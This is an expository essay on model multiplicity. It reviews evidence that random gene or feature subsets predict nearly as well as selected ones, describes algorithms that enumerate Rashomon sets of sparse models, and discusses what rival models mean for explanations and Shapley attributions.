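Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested gene signatures on data from 295 Dutch breast-cancer patients, 79 of whom had died. For each signature, they calculated the weighted combination of its genes that varied most among the patients, split the patients at the median of that combination, and compared survival in the two halves. They chose the weights without using the survival data, so the weights could not overfit it.

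Three gene signatures that had nothing to do with cancer were all significantly associated with survival. One recorded the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, another the location of skin cells on the body, and the third the effect of social defeat on mouse brains. Survival was also significantly associated with 26% of individual genes and more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes.

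A significant association with survival shows only that a signature is better than nothing. Venet and colleagues therefore compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Eleven had a weaker association with survival than the median random signature, and only 18 (38%) had a stronger association than at least 95% of the random signatures. In a second cohort of about 390 patients, that share was roughly 30%.

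Most of the random signatures succeeded because they picked up a shared factor, how fast tumour cells divide. About 58% of the measured genes were correlated with an index of cell division, and adjusting the data for that index removed most of the association between signatures and survival.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises several objections to Venet and colleagues' test of the three unrelated signatures. The signatures had low hazard ratios (the death rate in one half of the patients divided by the rate in the other) of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. Venet and colleagues also tested them on only one cohort and counted an association in either direction as a success, whereas a biological hypothesis usually predicts the direction. The objection about hazard ratios is a good one, because the 47 published signatures had a median of 3.8 in the same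 cohort. The signature for laughter was therefore associated with survival but predicted it less well than a typical cancer signature. The objection about using one cohort is weaker, because the comparison between published and random signatures gave similar results in a second cohort.

*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared the predictive accuracy of eight methods for choosing 100 genes with that of a random choice of 100 genes, using four breast-cancer data sets. With the simplest classifier tested, random genes had an average AUC of 0.62. The best selection method, which ranks genes by a t-test, reached 0.66, and the worst got 0.58. No method was significantly better than random choice, but the results varied so much between data sets and test samples that a real difference of a few hundredths could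 easily have gone undetected. With fewer genes, the advantage of selection over random choice grew.

### Thirty data sets and random forests

Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) make the broadest claim about random subsets in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*. They collected 30 data sets. Twenty-five measure gene activity, and nearly all of those concern cancer. The other five come from a 2003 feature-selection competition and include text, images of digits and an artificial problem. For each data set, they trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the cases and tested them on the rest. They drew 20 random subsets at each of 83 sizes, from one feature to 2,000, and compared the average performance with that of a forest trained on every feature.

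Their abstract reports that random subsets containing 0.02% to 1% of the features match or outperform both the full set and feature selection on 28 of the 30 data sets. It concludes that "any arbitrary set of features is as good as any other", but the detailed results support a weaker claim.

In their table of results, random subsets beat the full set's AUC on four data sets and match it on 11. On another six they come within 2%, and on seven within 5%. A 5% tolerance is generous for a tie. If the full set has an AUC of 0.99, a model within 5% of it may have an AUC of 0.94, and so put 6% of pairs of cases in the wrong order instead of 1%.

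The table and the text also differ on which two data sets are the exceptions. The table gives Dexter (news texts) and Madelon (the artificial problem). The text and the supplementary plots give Dexter and Dorothea, where the task is to predict whether a compound binds to a protein involved in blood clotting. The table lists Dorothea as a match, and the caption to the Madelon plot puts random subsets within 5% of the full set. Either way, random subsets fully match the full set on only about half of the data sets.

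Some of the successes also needed more than 1% of the features. On one single-cell lung-cancer data set, coming within 5% of the AUC achieved with all the genes required about 1,200 random genes, or 3.6% of the total. Coming within 5% of the accuracy required about 2,000. When Neekhra and colleagues trained on one lung-cancer data set and tested on another, 200 random genes were enough to match the AUC achieved with all the genes, but no random subset of any size they tried matched the accuracy.

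A random subset that is as accurate as the full set of genes may still be less accurate than a well-chosen subset. Neekhra and colleagues compared random subsets with six published gene selections, taken from only a few of the 30 data sets. In five of the six comparisons, the random subset had the same number of genes as the published one. The table shows the accuracies in percent.

| Task | Genes | All genes | Published genes | Random genes | Ensemble of random subsets |
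|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples from a large cancer atlas | 50 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| Two types of leukaemia | 35 | 94.3 | 86 | 79 | 90.1 |
| Two types of leukaemia | 51 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 86 | 93 |
| Two types of leukaemia, another method | 51 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 86 | 96 (200 genes per model) |
| Lung cancer | 5 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 64.7 |

In the five comparisons between sets of equal size, the published genes beat the random ones by between 7 and 13.4 percentage points. These gaps are imprecise because the leukaemia data cover only 72 patients. A 20% test set has about 15, so misclassifying one more patient lowers accuracy by almost seven points. Using any of the test patients to choose the published genes would also have inflated those genes' accuracy. Still, five gaps in the same direction are hard to reconcile with the claim that any set is as good as any other. In the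 sixth comparison, 100 random genes did almost as well as 500 published ones, classifying 93.5% of cases correctly compared with 94.2%.

Neekhra and colleagues put more weight on the ensembles in the last column, which rank in the top two in five of the six comparisons when those comparisons include versions with larger subsets. Each ensemble combines nine models trained on different random subsets, so an ensemble of 35-gene models can use up to 315 genes. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a random set of 35 genes is as good as a selected one. Even with this advantage, the ensembles in the table lost to the published genes in four of the five rows.

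The experiment does show that a typical subset of a few dozen to a few hundred genes predicts nearly as well as all the genes on most of these cancer data sets. This is good evidence of multiplicity. Two random draws of 200 genes from the 54,675 in one of the lung-cancer sets have fewer than one gene in common on average, so the draws that performed well used almost completely different genes.

### Learning from the lowest-ranked genes

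In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions, boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on five cancer data sets with between 916 and 17,600 samples, far more than in the early signature studies. They ranked the genes by how much each trained model relied on them, using integrated gradients for most of the models. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to each gene as the input moves from a reference sample to the real one. Then they trained new models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked genes.

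One task was to tell breast tumours from healthy breast tissue, using 14,373 genes. Most of the models reached their best performance with the ten highest-ranked genes, at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of about 99%. The 100 lowest-ranked genes were also enough. When the task was to distinguish five subtypes of breast cancer, the gap in performance between high-ranked and low-ranked genes was small, and random genes generally fell in between.

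A gene ranked low in this experiment could still be very informative, because a low rank meant only that one model made little use of it. About 90% of the genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, so most of the genes at the bottom of the ranking must have differed too. Bontonou and colleagues found that the rankings from logistic regression and the simpler neural network each correlated only moderately, at around 0.45, with a standard test of the difference between the classes. That network did better on genes chosen by a separate statistical method than on its own highest-ranked genes. It had probably made little use of many good genes because it already had enough others.

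Some of the 90% may have nothing to do with cancer. At least part of the healthy tissue came from a different project than the tumours, and differences in how the two projects collected and handled samples could affect thousands of genes. Processing all the data with the same pipeline reduces this problem but can't remove differences that arose before the measurements.

The high-ranked genes still had an advantage, because ten of them classified as well as 100 low-ranked ones. That is a good reason to prefer them for a classifier that uses only ten genes.

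### Data sets on which random subsets lose

Madelon is the clearest case where one would expect random subsets to fail, because its designers mixed 20 useful features with 480 that contain no information about the label. A random subset of five features, or 1% of the total, misses all 20 useful ones about 81% of the time. Including one or two useful features usually helps little, because the label depends on a combination of five underlying quantities. A subset of 100 random features would contain four useful ones on average, which may be why Neekhra and colleagues describe Madelon as a failure in one place and a near-match in another.

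Of the 20 useful features in Madelon, 15 are combinations of the other five, so several small subsets can predict equally well even though nearly all small subsets predict poorly.

Dexter is a more natural example, and Neekhra and colleagues consistently report it as a failure. The task is to find news stories about corporate acquisitions in a dataset of 600 documents and 20,000 features. A handful of words probably reveals the topic, and a random sample of the vocabulary will usually miss most of them.

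Random genes can also predict worse than selected ones on biological data. *BAGE* (2026) describes a method for predicting people's ages from gene activity in their blood cells, and compares genes chosen for their statistical association with age against random genes. The comparison covered set sizes from 50 to 2,000, with ten random draws at each size. The selected genes predicted new cases better at nearly every size, and did best with 150 genes. Because the method predicts a number rather than a category, the result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, but it shows that random choice isn't always competitive on large gene-activity data sets.

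### Which tasks produce ties?

These results suggest that random subsets do well when a large share of the features is informative. About 90% of genes differ between breast tumours and healthy tissue, and the 100 genes that a model used least were enough to tell the two apart. About a quarter of genes are associated with survival in breast cancer. When Venet and colleagues drew random signatures of the same sizes as 1,890 published gene sets, 77% were also associated with survival. In Madelon, 4% of the features are informative. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a significance test finds more informative genes in a larger sample, but their order is probably right.

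Ties are also more common when the classes are easy to separate. In one of the lung-cancer data sets that Neekhra and colleagues used, tumour and healthy samples formed clearly distinct groups, and 20 random genes matched the AUC of the full set. In another, the groups overlapped more, and it took 100 random genes to match the full set. This may be partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if most reasonable subsets are right 99% of the time, the best one can't be much better.

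Small samples also contribute to ties by making real differences hard to see. This affects the studies with 100 patients or fewer, where a test set often has about 20. But ties also occur in larger samples. Neekhra and colleagues found that random genes matched the full set on 10,223 tumours, and Bontonou and colleagues had over a thousand samples for their breast-tumour task. Neekhra and colleagues also suggest that tasks with two classes favour random subsets, but their evidence is mixed. The 10,223 tumours belong to 33 classes, while Dexter and Madelon have two each.

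Subset size matters as much as the data. In several of these experiments, randomly chosen subsets performed nearly as well as selected ones when they had 100 genes or more, but did much worse with 5, 35 or 50. So the case for treating all subsets alike is weakest for very sparse classifiers, whose features people are most likely to read as explanations.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Ein-Dor et al. and Michiels et al. reanalysed the same Dutch breast-cancer data, and the 295 patients in the random-signature study include 61 from that original group. Outside gene activity, the random-subset tests described here cover only the five competition data sets, too few to estimate how often ties occur in fields such as lending or text classification.

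### Many good subsets, or any subset at all?

The claim that many different subsets predict about as well as the best known subset is easy to confuse with the claim that any subset of the same size does. A random baseline tests the second claim directly because it measures how a typical subset performs. When the random subsets predict worse than the best known subset, the baseline provides little evidence about the first claim.

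In one comparison, 50 published genes gave the right answer in 95.6% of cases and 50 random genes in 87.2%. There are more than 10^150 ways to choose 50 genes from the 20,253 in that data set. If only one subset in a million were as good as the published one, there would still be more than 10^144 equally good subsets, yet 20 random draws would almost certainly miss them all. The result is strong evidence against the claim that any 50 genes will do, but it leaves open whether the published 50 are special.

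The same reasoning applies to the 18 breast-cancer signatures that beat more than 95% of random ones. Selecting their genes worked better than a typical random choice, but if even 1% of random signatures of the same size do as well, each of the 18 has an enormous number of rivals. For the 29 signatures that failed the test, at least one random signature in 20 was as closely associated with survival, so Venet and colleagues found rivals by drawing genes at random. When good subsets are rarer than that, finding them takes a deliberate search.

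## How can the equally good sparse models be found and counted?

Fitting a model to each support and keeping those within the tolerance would find every good subset, but the number of supports grows very quickly with the number of features. There are p!/(k!·(p−k)!) supports of size k among p features, so 20,000 genes have about 2.7 × 10^19 supports of size five. A computer that fitted a million models a second would need more than 800,000 years to try them all. Trying every decision tree is even harder, because the same features can appear in many arrangements. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* that only ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10^20 trees with at most four levels of questions.

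A faster search has to skip most candidates. If every skipped candidate is provably outside the tolerance, the search is a complete enumeration and its count is exact. Without such a proof, the search yields only a sample, which gives a minimum for the number of good models. The models it missed may be quite unlike the ones it found.

### Six supports by hand

Suppose a data set has four features, A, B, C and D, and B is a near-copy of A. Each model uses exactly two features, so there are six possible pairs, or supports. The table gives invented values for the lowest loss attainable with each.

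| Support | Loss | Within 0.005 of the best? | Within 0.02 of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.200 | yes | yes |
| B, C | 0.203 | yes | yes |
| A, D | 0.212 | no | yes |
| B, D | 0.216 | no | yes |
| A, B | 0.280 | no | no |
| C, D | 0.290 | no | no |

The Rashomon set has two supports at the narrow tolerance and four at the wide one.

An analyst could find the smaller set without fitting all six models. Suppose a model with A, B and D has a loss of 0.210. No pair of these three features can do better, because the larger model could give the third feature a weight of zero. At a tolerance of 0.005 the limit is 0.205, so this one fit rules out {A, B}, {A, D} and {B, D}. At a tolerance of 0.02 the limit is 0.220, and the same fit rules out nothing. A wider tolerance therefore enlarges the set and also slows the search, because fewer models can be ruled out without fitting them.

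This method is called branch and bound. The algorithm divides the candidates into groups, or branches, and calculates a lower bound for each branch, a loss that no member can go below. If the lower bound is above the limit, the algorithm discards, or prunes, the whole branch.

### Enumerating every good tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. Xin and colleagues developed TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to enumerate the whole Rashomon set of sparse decision trees on real data. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The algorithm works as follows:

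1. It finds the best tree with an existing method and sets the limit from that tree's score. If the best score is 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, the limit is 0.22.
2. It builds trees from the top down and calculates a lower bound for each unfinished one. The bound counts the errors in the finished leaves and the penalty for all the leaves so far, and it assumes that the unfinished parts will make no errors. Suppose an unfinished tree has four leaves, and its finished leaves already misclassify 19% of all cases. Its bound is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, so TreeFARMS discards it along with every tree that extends it.
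3. It tightens the bound where it can. If two cases have identical features but different labels, every tree gets at least one of them wrong, so the algorithm adds such unavoidable errors for the unfinished parts. It also looks one step ahead. Another split would add at least one leaf, so if the bound plus λ is above the limit, no extension can qualify.
4. It treats the two groups of cases on either side of a split as separate, smaller problems. After solving them, it pairs the trees for the left group with the trees for the right group and keeps the pairs whose combined score is within the limit. If another tree later produces the same group of cases, the algorithm reuses the stored solution.

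The set may be too large to store as a plain list of trees, so TreeFARMS groups trees that handle the same cases and have the same score. Xin and colleagues give an example with ten cases, five on each side of the first split. The left side has five possible trees with three different scores (0.30, 0.20 and 0.10), and the right side has three trees with two scores (0.20 and 0.10). These trees can be combined in 15 ways, but the algorithm needs to check only six sums. One sum, 0.30 + 0.20, is above the limit of 0.40, which rules out one combination. The other 14 trees fit into three records, for total scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The saving grows with the size of the set, because there are only about as many possible error rates as cases, while there can be many times more trees.

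On the COMPAS records, with 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features, TreeFARMS took three seconds to find about 265,000 trees within 10% of the best score. In the same time, a random forest produced about 200 trees that belonged to the set. On a small artificial data set called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In that time, BART, which samples trees in proportion to their probability given the data, found 488 distinct trees, almost none of them within the tolerance. Rashomon sets can also be small. On US congressional voting records, TreeFARMS proved that only one tree was within 15% of the best score.

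### Listing the best trees first

TreeFARMS users must set the tolerance in advance, and the trees are returned in no particular order. A user who sets it too high may run out of memory, and one who stops the search early may not have the best trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with SORTD, an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst. The user can stop after any number of trees and know that no better tree is missing.

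For example, if the best two subtrees on the left of a split score 0.10 and 0.40 and the best two on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20, ignoring the leaf penalty. The next best combination replaces one of the two subtrees with the second-best on its side, so it scores either 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. SORTD returns the tree that scores 0.42 and puts the other in a queue. It builds further subtrees only when it needs them. To save work on the bottom two levels of a tree, it counts how often each pair of features occurs together in each class and calculates the errors of all the small trees from those counts.

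Arslan and colleagues compared SORTD with TreeFARMS on 30 data sets, using tolerances that gave between ten and a million trees. With λ = 0.001, SORTD was on average 87 times as fast for trees up to four levels deep and 24 times as fast for five levels. Both figures understate the difference, because the researchers stopped any run that reached 300 seconds, as many TreeFARMS runs did, especially at five levels. With λ = 0.1, which makes the search much easier, SORTD was six times as fast at five levels. SORTD also used less than a gigabyte of memory in most runs, while TreeFARMS sometimes used tens of gigabytes.

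The largest of these data sets had 92 features, far fewer than the thousands in gene-activity data. Searches over linear models can handle more features.

### Swapping features in a linear model

*FasterRisk*, the algorithm behind the two breast-lesion scores, first builds one good sparse model by adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each size. To find alternatives, it drops one feature from the finished model, tries other features in its place, refits the weights, and keeps each new model whose loss is within the tolerance. It then repeats this for the model's other features. The two breast-lesion scores differ by one such swap: one has oval shape where the other has age 45 or over.

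Swapping is fast because few supports differ from a given one by a single feature. With 1,000 features, a support of size five has 5 × 995 = 4,975 such neighbours, out of about eight trillion supports of that size. But if every model in the pool is one swap away from the same five-feature model, any two of them share at least three features, so we cannot tell from the pool whether a completely different support would do as well. The starting model may not be the best one either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming in their search that one of the best models of a given size contains one of the best models with one feature fewer. This assumption can fail when features are useful only in combination.

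### A complete search over supports

Liu and Lodi use branch and bound to make the search complete. Their method covers generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Each feature has a switch that is on if the model may use it and off if it may not. A branch fixes some switches and leaves the others free.

To calculate the lower bound for a branch, the algorithm lets the free switches take fractional values such as 0.4, as long as all the switches add up to at most k. Every real support in the branch is also an option in this relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum cannot be above the loss of any of them. The relaxed problem is also much easier to solve because it is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest. The algorithm then turns the relaxed solution into a real support by keeping the features with the largest weights and refitting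 the weights on that support. If the bound is not high enough to rule out the branch, the algorithm splits it in two on the free feature with the largest weight, with that feature's switch on in one new branch and off in the other.

A search for only the best model can prune a branch as soon as its bound is no better than the best loss found so far. To collect a Rashomon set, Liu and Lodi prune a branch only when its bound is above (1 + ε) times that loss, and they store every support they find within this limit. When the search finds a better model, the limit falls, and they drop any stored supports whose loss now exceeds it. The pool of supports is complete once no branches are left.

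The new method processes thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU), while earlier software examined them one at a time. On an artificial logistic-regression problem with 500 cases, 500 features and supports of size ten, the new method examined 3.76 million branches in 72 minutes and proved that its best model was optimal. The earlier software examined 45,117 branches and reached the three-hour time limit without a proof. A similar problem with 16,000 features took the new method less than two minutes because it also had 16,000 cases, and more cases make good supports easier to tell from bad ones. On the Dorothea drug-binding data, which has 89,989 features, the method took 34 seconds for supports of size five and 37 minutes for size 45. These times are for finding a single optimal model. Collecting a whole Rashomon set takes longer because the algorithm can prune fewer branches.

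Each entry in the saved pool contains a support, the weights refitted on that support, and the resulting loss. Since the full set may be too large to store, the user can choose to keep only the best N supports. If more than N supports are within the tolerance, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best N, but it does not count the rest.

Liu and Lodi demonstrate the pool on artificial data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features. The labels depend on every hundredth feature (100, 200 and so on), and neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.9. They saved the best 1,000 supports of size ten within 10% of the lowest loss. The features that appeared most often were nearly all true ones, but feature 599 appeared in place of 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they can replace each other, but someone who saw only one model containing 599 could not tell this.

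### What a count leaves out

The number of models within a given tolerance can vary greatly between data sets. Arslan and colleagues calculated how wide the tolerance must be to include a given number of trees with at most four levels, using λ = 0.01. The table shows the results for four of their data sets, with tolerances relative to the best score.

| Data set | At least 10 trees | At least 1,000 trees | At least 1 million trees |
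|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 16% | 34% | 58% |
| Car evaluation | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| Heart scans | under 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A tolerance of 16% is just large enough to admit ten trees on the thyroid data, but it admits more than a million on the heart scans. On the COMPAS records, widening the tolerance from 10% to 15% and halving the leaf penalty increased the number of trees from about 265,000 to 10^12.

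Many of these trees differ in trivial ways. By default, SORTD includes trees with a split that leads to the same prediction on both sides, which changes only the number of leaves. More importantly, many trees share the same support. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets, so the 265,000 COMPAS trees must average more than 60 per support. The supports are also less varied than their number suggests, because four of the 12 features are age cutoffs and another four describe the number of prior offences. When Xin and colleagues mapped the Rashomon set for Monk2, they removed one kind of repetition by keeping only the best tree for each set of features.

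Near-duplicate features also inflate a count of supports. In the four-feature example, the two supports within 0.005 of the best are {A, C} and {B, C}, which differ only in whether they use A or its near-copy B. Adding a near-copy of C would raise the count from two to four but add almost no new information to the data.

A count is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much the supports differ. A common choice is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two supports share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

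J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|.

The index is 1 for identical supports and 0 for supports with no shared features. The two breast-lesion scores share four features and use six between them, so their index is 4/6, or 0.67. Two supports of size ten that differ only in using feature 599 or 600 have an index of 9/11, or 0.82. The index for {A, C} and {B, C} is 1/3. If another data set also had exactly two good supports, but they were {A, C} and {B, D}, the count would be the same and the index would be 0.

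The Jaccard index compares which features the models use, not the information those features carry. If C′ is a near-copy of C, then {A, C} and {B, C′} have an index of 0 even though they are almost the same model. A similar problem arises with breast-cancer signatures that have few genes in common but reflect much of the same biology. An analyst can reduce this problem by grouping highly correlated features before comparing supports.

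### Fitting several supports at once

For many purposes, a short list of clearly different supports is more useful than a complete set full of near-duplicates. *GEMSS* (Henclová and Šmídl, 2026) describes a method that searches for such a list in a single fit. It starts from a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each combination of weights, given the data and a prior preference for small supports. When several supports fit about equally well, the posterior has separate peaks.

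GEMSS approximates the posterior with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, called components, and adjusts them together. Placing two components on the same peak makes the approximation worse, so they tend to settle on different peaks. The features with the largest weights at a component's centre form one support. A final step merges similar supports to leave the number the user asked for.

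Henclová and Šmídl tested the method on artificial regression problems with 100 cases and 200 features. Each problem had three planted supports of ten features, each sufficient to predict the outcome. They varied how many features all three supports shared. One of their measures, union-F1, compares the pooled features from all the returned supports with all the planted features. It is close to 1 only if the method finds most of the planted features and few others. Dissimilarity is 1 minus the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of supports. The strongest competing method was ALFESE, which adapts ordinary feature-selection methods to return several solutions that differ by a chosen amount.

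| Features common to all three planted supports | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union-F1, GEMSS | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Union-F1, ALFESE | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Dissimilarity of the planted supports | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Dissimilarity of the supports GEMSS returned | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

GEMSS was clearly the best at finding the relevant features. Henclová and Šmídl also say that it recovers the correct amount of overlap, but the table supports this only roughly. The true dissimilarity falls from 1.00 to 0.33, while the GEMSS figure goes from 0.83 to 0.59, so its supports are too similar when the true ones are disjoint and too different when they overlap. Union-F1 pools the features before scoring them, so a method could get a perfect score while mixing up which features belong together. The test also gave every method the correct number and size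 of the supports, which an analyst with real data would not know.

On a real diabetes dataset with 132 samples and 222 features, GEMSS returned eight supports with an average dissimilarity of 0.74. Classifiers built on them had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A simpler method that repeatedly fits a lasso to resampled data did about as well, and its supports were more varied. GEMSS had a clearer advantage on preterm birth data with 487 features, where its supports had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the repeated lasso. The researchers tried 11 classifiers on each support and reported the best, so all of these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They also set the number of supports to eight in advance, so the result doesn't show how many good supports exist.

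## Do rival models make an explanation of one model false?

A correct description of one model stays correct no matter how many rivals the model has. Suppose a hospital ward's fever monitor reads two thermometers, x1 and x2, in degrees above the average patient's temperature. The two readings were identical in every record the engineers used to build the monitor. Its score is f = x1, and it sounds an alarm when the score reaches 1.5. The engineers could have chosen g = x2 instead, which would have given the same alarms on every record.

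The statement "f uses x1" is still true, and anyone can check it. Changing x2 while holding x1 fixed never changes f's score, and changing x1 always does. Neither test involves g, so the results don't depend on whether g or other rules like it exist.

The choice of f was arbitrary, but that does not make an explanation of f arbitrary. Even if the engineers chose f by tossing a coin, the monitor now contains one particular rule, and a description of that rule can be right or wrong.

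### What people want from an explanation

The best objection is that people usually ask for an explanation to judge or change a decision, rather than out of curiosity about a formula. An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know whether the refusal was warranted and what would change it, and rival models matter to both questions.

Marx and colleagues point out that if competing models disagree about a loan applicant, explanations of their predictions may contradict each other, and an applicant who sees only one explanation may think the refusal is better justified than it is. They propose two measures of this disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the bank switched to a single good rival. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good rival gives a different prediction. In the COMPAS records, the ambiguity at a tolerance of 1% was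 44%, more than twice the discrepancy.

The more accurate two models are, the fewer predictions they can disagree on. They can disagree on a yes-or-no prediction only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model errs on 5% of cases and a rival on 6%, they disagree on at most 11%. If the error rates are 30% and 31%, the limit is 61%.

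An explanation may also stop applying when the model is retrained. Breiman reports that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A bank that retrains its model every few months might tell an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, then refuse her again after she pays it off, because the new model relies on recent credit inquiries instead.

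These are good reasons to doubt that the debt warranted the refusal, or that paying it off will secure a loan next year, but not to doubt that the first model refused her because of her debt. A sentence like "we refused you because of your debt" can suggest all three claims. A lender could separate them by saying which version of the model made the decision and whether equally good models agree with it. If they all refuse the applicant, but for different reasons, the refusal is better supported than any one of the reasons. If half of them would approve her, the refusal depended on the choice of model. Marx and colleagues think that people in this position should be able to contest the prediction and have a say in which model the lender uses.

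### Breiman's warning and Rudin's reply

Breiman does not use the Rashomon effect to dispute descriptions of a fixed model. He calls it a truism that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He complains that statisticians forget this, especially when the model is simple enough to read. In one of his examples, a statistician fitted a linear regression of university salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objects that the analysis focused on the model and neglected whether the data could answer the question.

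He also gives a medical example, with data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The standardised coefficients of a logistic regression suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important of the 19. But a logistic regression with only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives. In a random forest, the most important variables were 12 and 17 instead. Forests that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better. The two variables were highly correlated and could stand in for each other. An earlier analysis of resampled versions of the data had found that none of four supposedly important variables, including number 12, was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman's explanation is that 12 was selected in some samples and 17 in others.

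Breiman concluded that analysts should first look for accurate models, even ones that are hard to read, and then extract information from them. He believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called this the Occam dilemma. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

Rudin replies that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma, because if many models are nearly optimal, some are likely to be simple. Rudin and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. They assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four. A larger set has room for more balls, which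 raises this minimum.

The FICO credit data fit this account. A decision tree with seven leaves was right on about 72% of test cases, and so was an additive model that gives points for each of 11 features. Boosted trees, a random forest, support vector machines and an eight-layer neural network had accuracies between 69.7% and 72.7%. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, a credit-scoring researcher who replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley had found that scorecards with 27 to 36 features performed equally well, and that one scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for tabular data with noisy outcomes.

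The restriction to noisy outcomes matters because Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition, where the right label is rarely in doubt. The geometric argument also depends on the simple models lying close enough to the complex ones. A Rashomon set could contain an enormous number of complex models and no simple one, so Rudin's claim that the effect "nullifies" the dilemma is too strong in general, though it fits data sets like FICO's.

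Nobody has to guess what a simple model does, which is its main advantage for explanation. Rudin and colleagues say that the explanations of interpretable models are "faithful and complete by design", because the explanation is the model. An explanation fitted afterwards to a complex model may name factors that the model did not rely on. Rudin and colleagues also point out that a large Rashomon set does not make it easier to explain a complex model already chosen. A fixed model's outputs contain no noise, so a simple imitation has to reproduce one particular function and usually loses accuracy. An analyst who wants a readable model is therefore better off fitting one to the original data than to the complex model's outputs.

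Breiman and Rudin disagree about how accurate simple models can be, but they agree on what a description of one establishes. Rudin says that a model can be interpretable without having a causal interpretation. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from past crimes can be clear even though past crimes do not cause future ones. A large Rashomon set that contains one readable model also probably contains others that use different sets of features. Each would have an exact explanation, but none of those explanations would settle which features matter in the world.

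### Two ways to divide the credit

When a model is too complex to read, analysts often summarise it with attributions, and a single fixed model can have several different sets of them. Shapley values, one of the most popular kinds, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between its output for one case and its average output among the features.

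Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in a set S. If we reveal the features one at a time, each one changes v by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

It is hard to decide what to expect when some features are unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. The conditional version, also called observational, fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. The choice matters for the fever monitor, where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. The baseline is 0, the reading of an average patient.

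| Known readings | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
| x2 only | 0 | x1 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The interventional and conditional versions of the Shapley values differ only when x2 is the sole known reading. The interventional version leaves x1 at its average, so learning x2 doesn't change the expected output. x1 gets all the credit in both orders, and the values are (x1, 0). In the conditional version, x2 determines x1, so whichever reading comes first gets all the credit. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so the values are (x1/2, x1/2). For a patient two degrees above average, the attribution is either (2, 0) or (1, 1), though the model, the patient and the data are the same.

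The copies need not be exact. If the readings follow a joint bell curve with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, and both are two degrees above average, the conditional values are (1.1, 0.9). Adding columns to the data also changes the conditional values. With ten identical thermometers, each would get 0.2, even though the monitor still read only one.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are right in general, and that the choice should depend on what the analyst wants to know. Interventional values are true to the model because they give credit only to features the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they reflect correlations among features.

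Health-survey data on 25,535 people illustrate the difference between interventional and conditional values. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with features in the model. Including BMI in the analysis also reduced the credit those features received.

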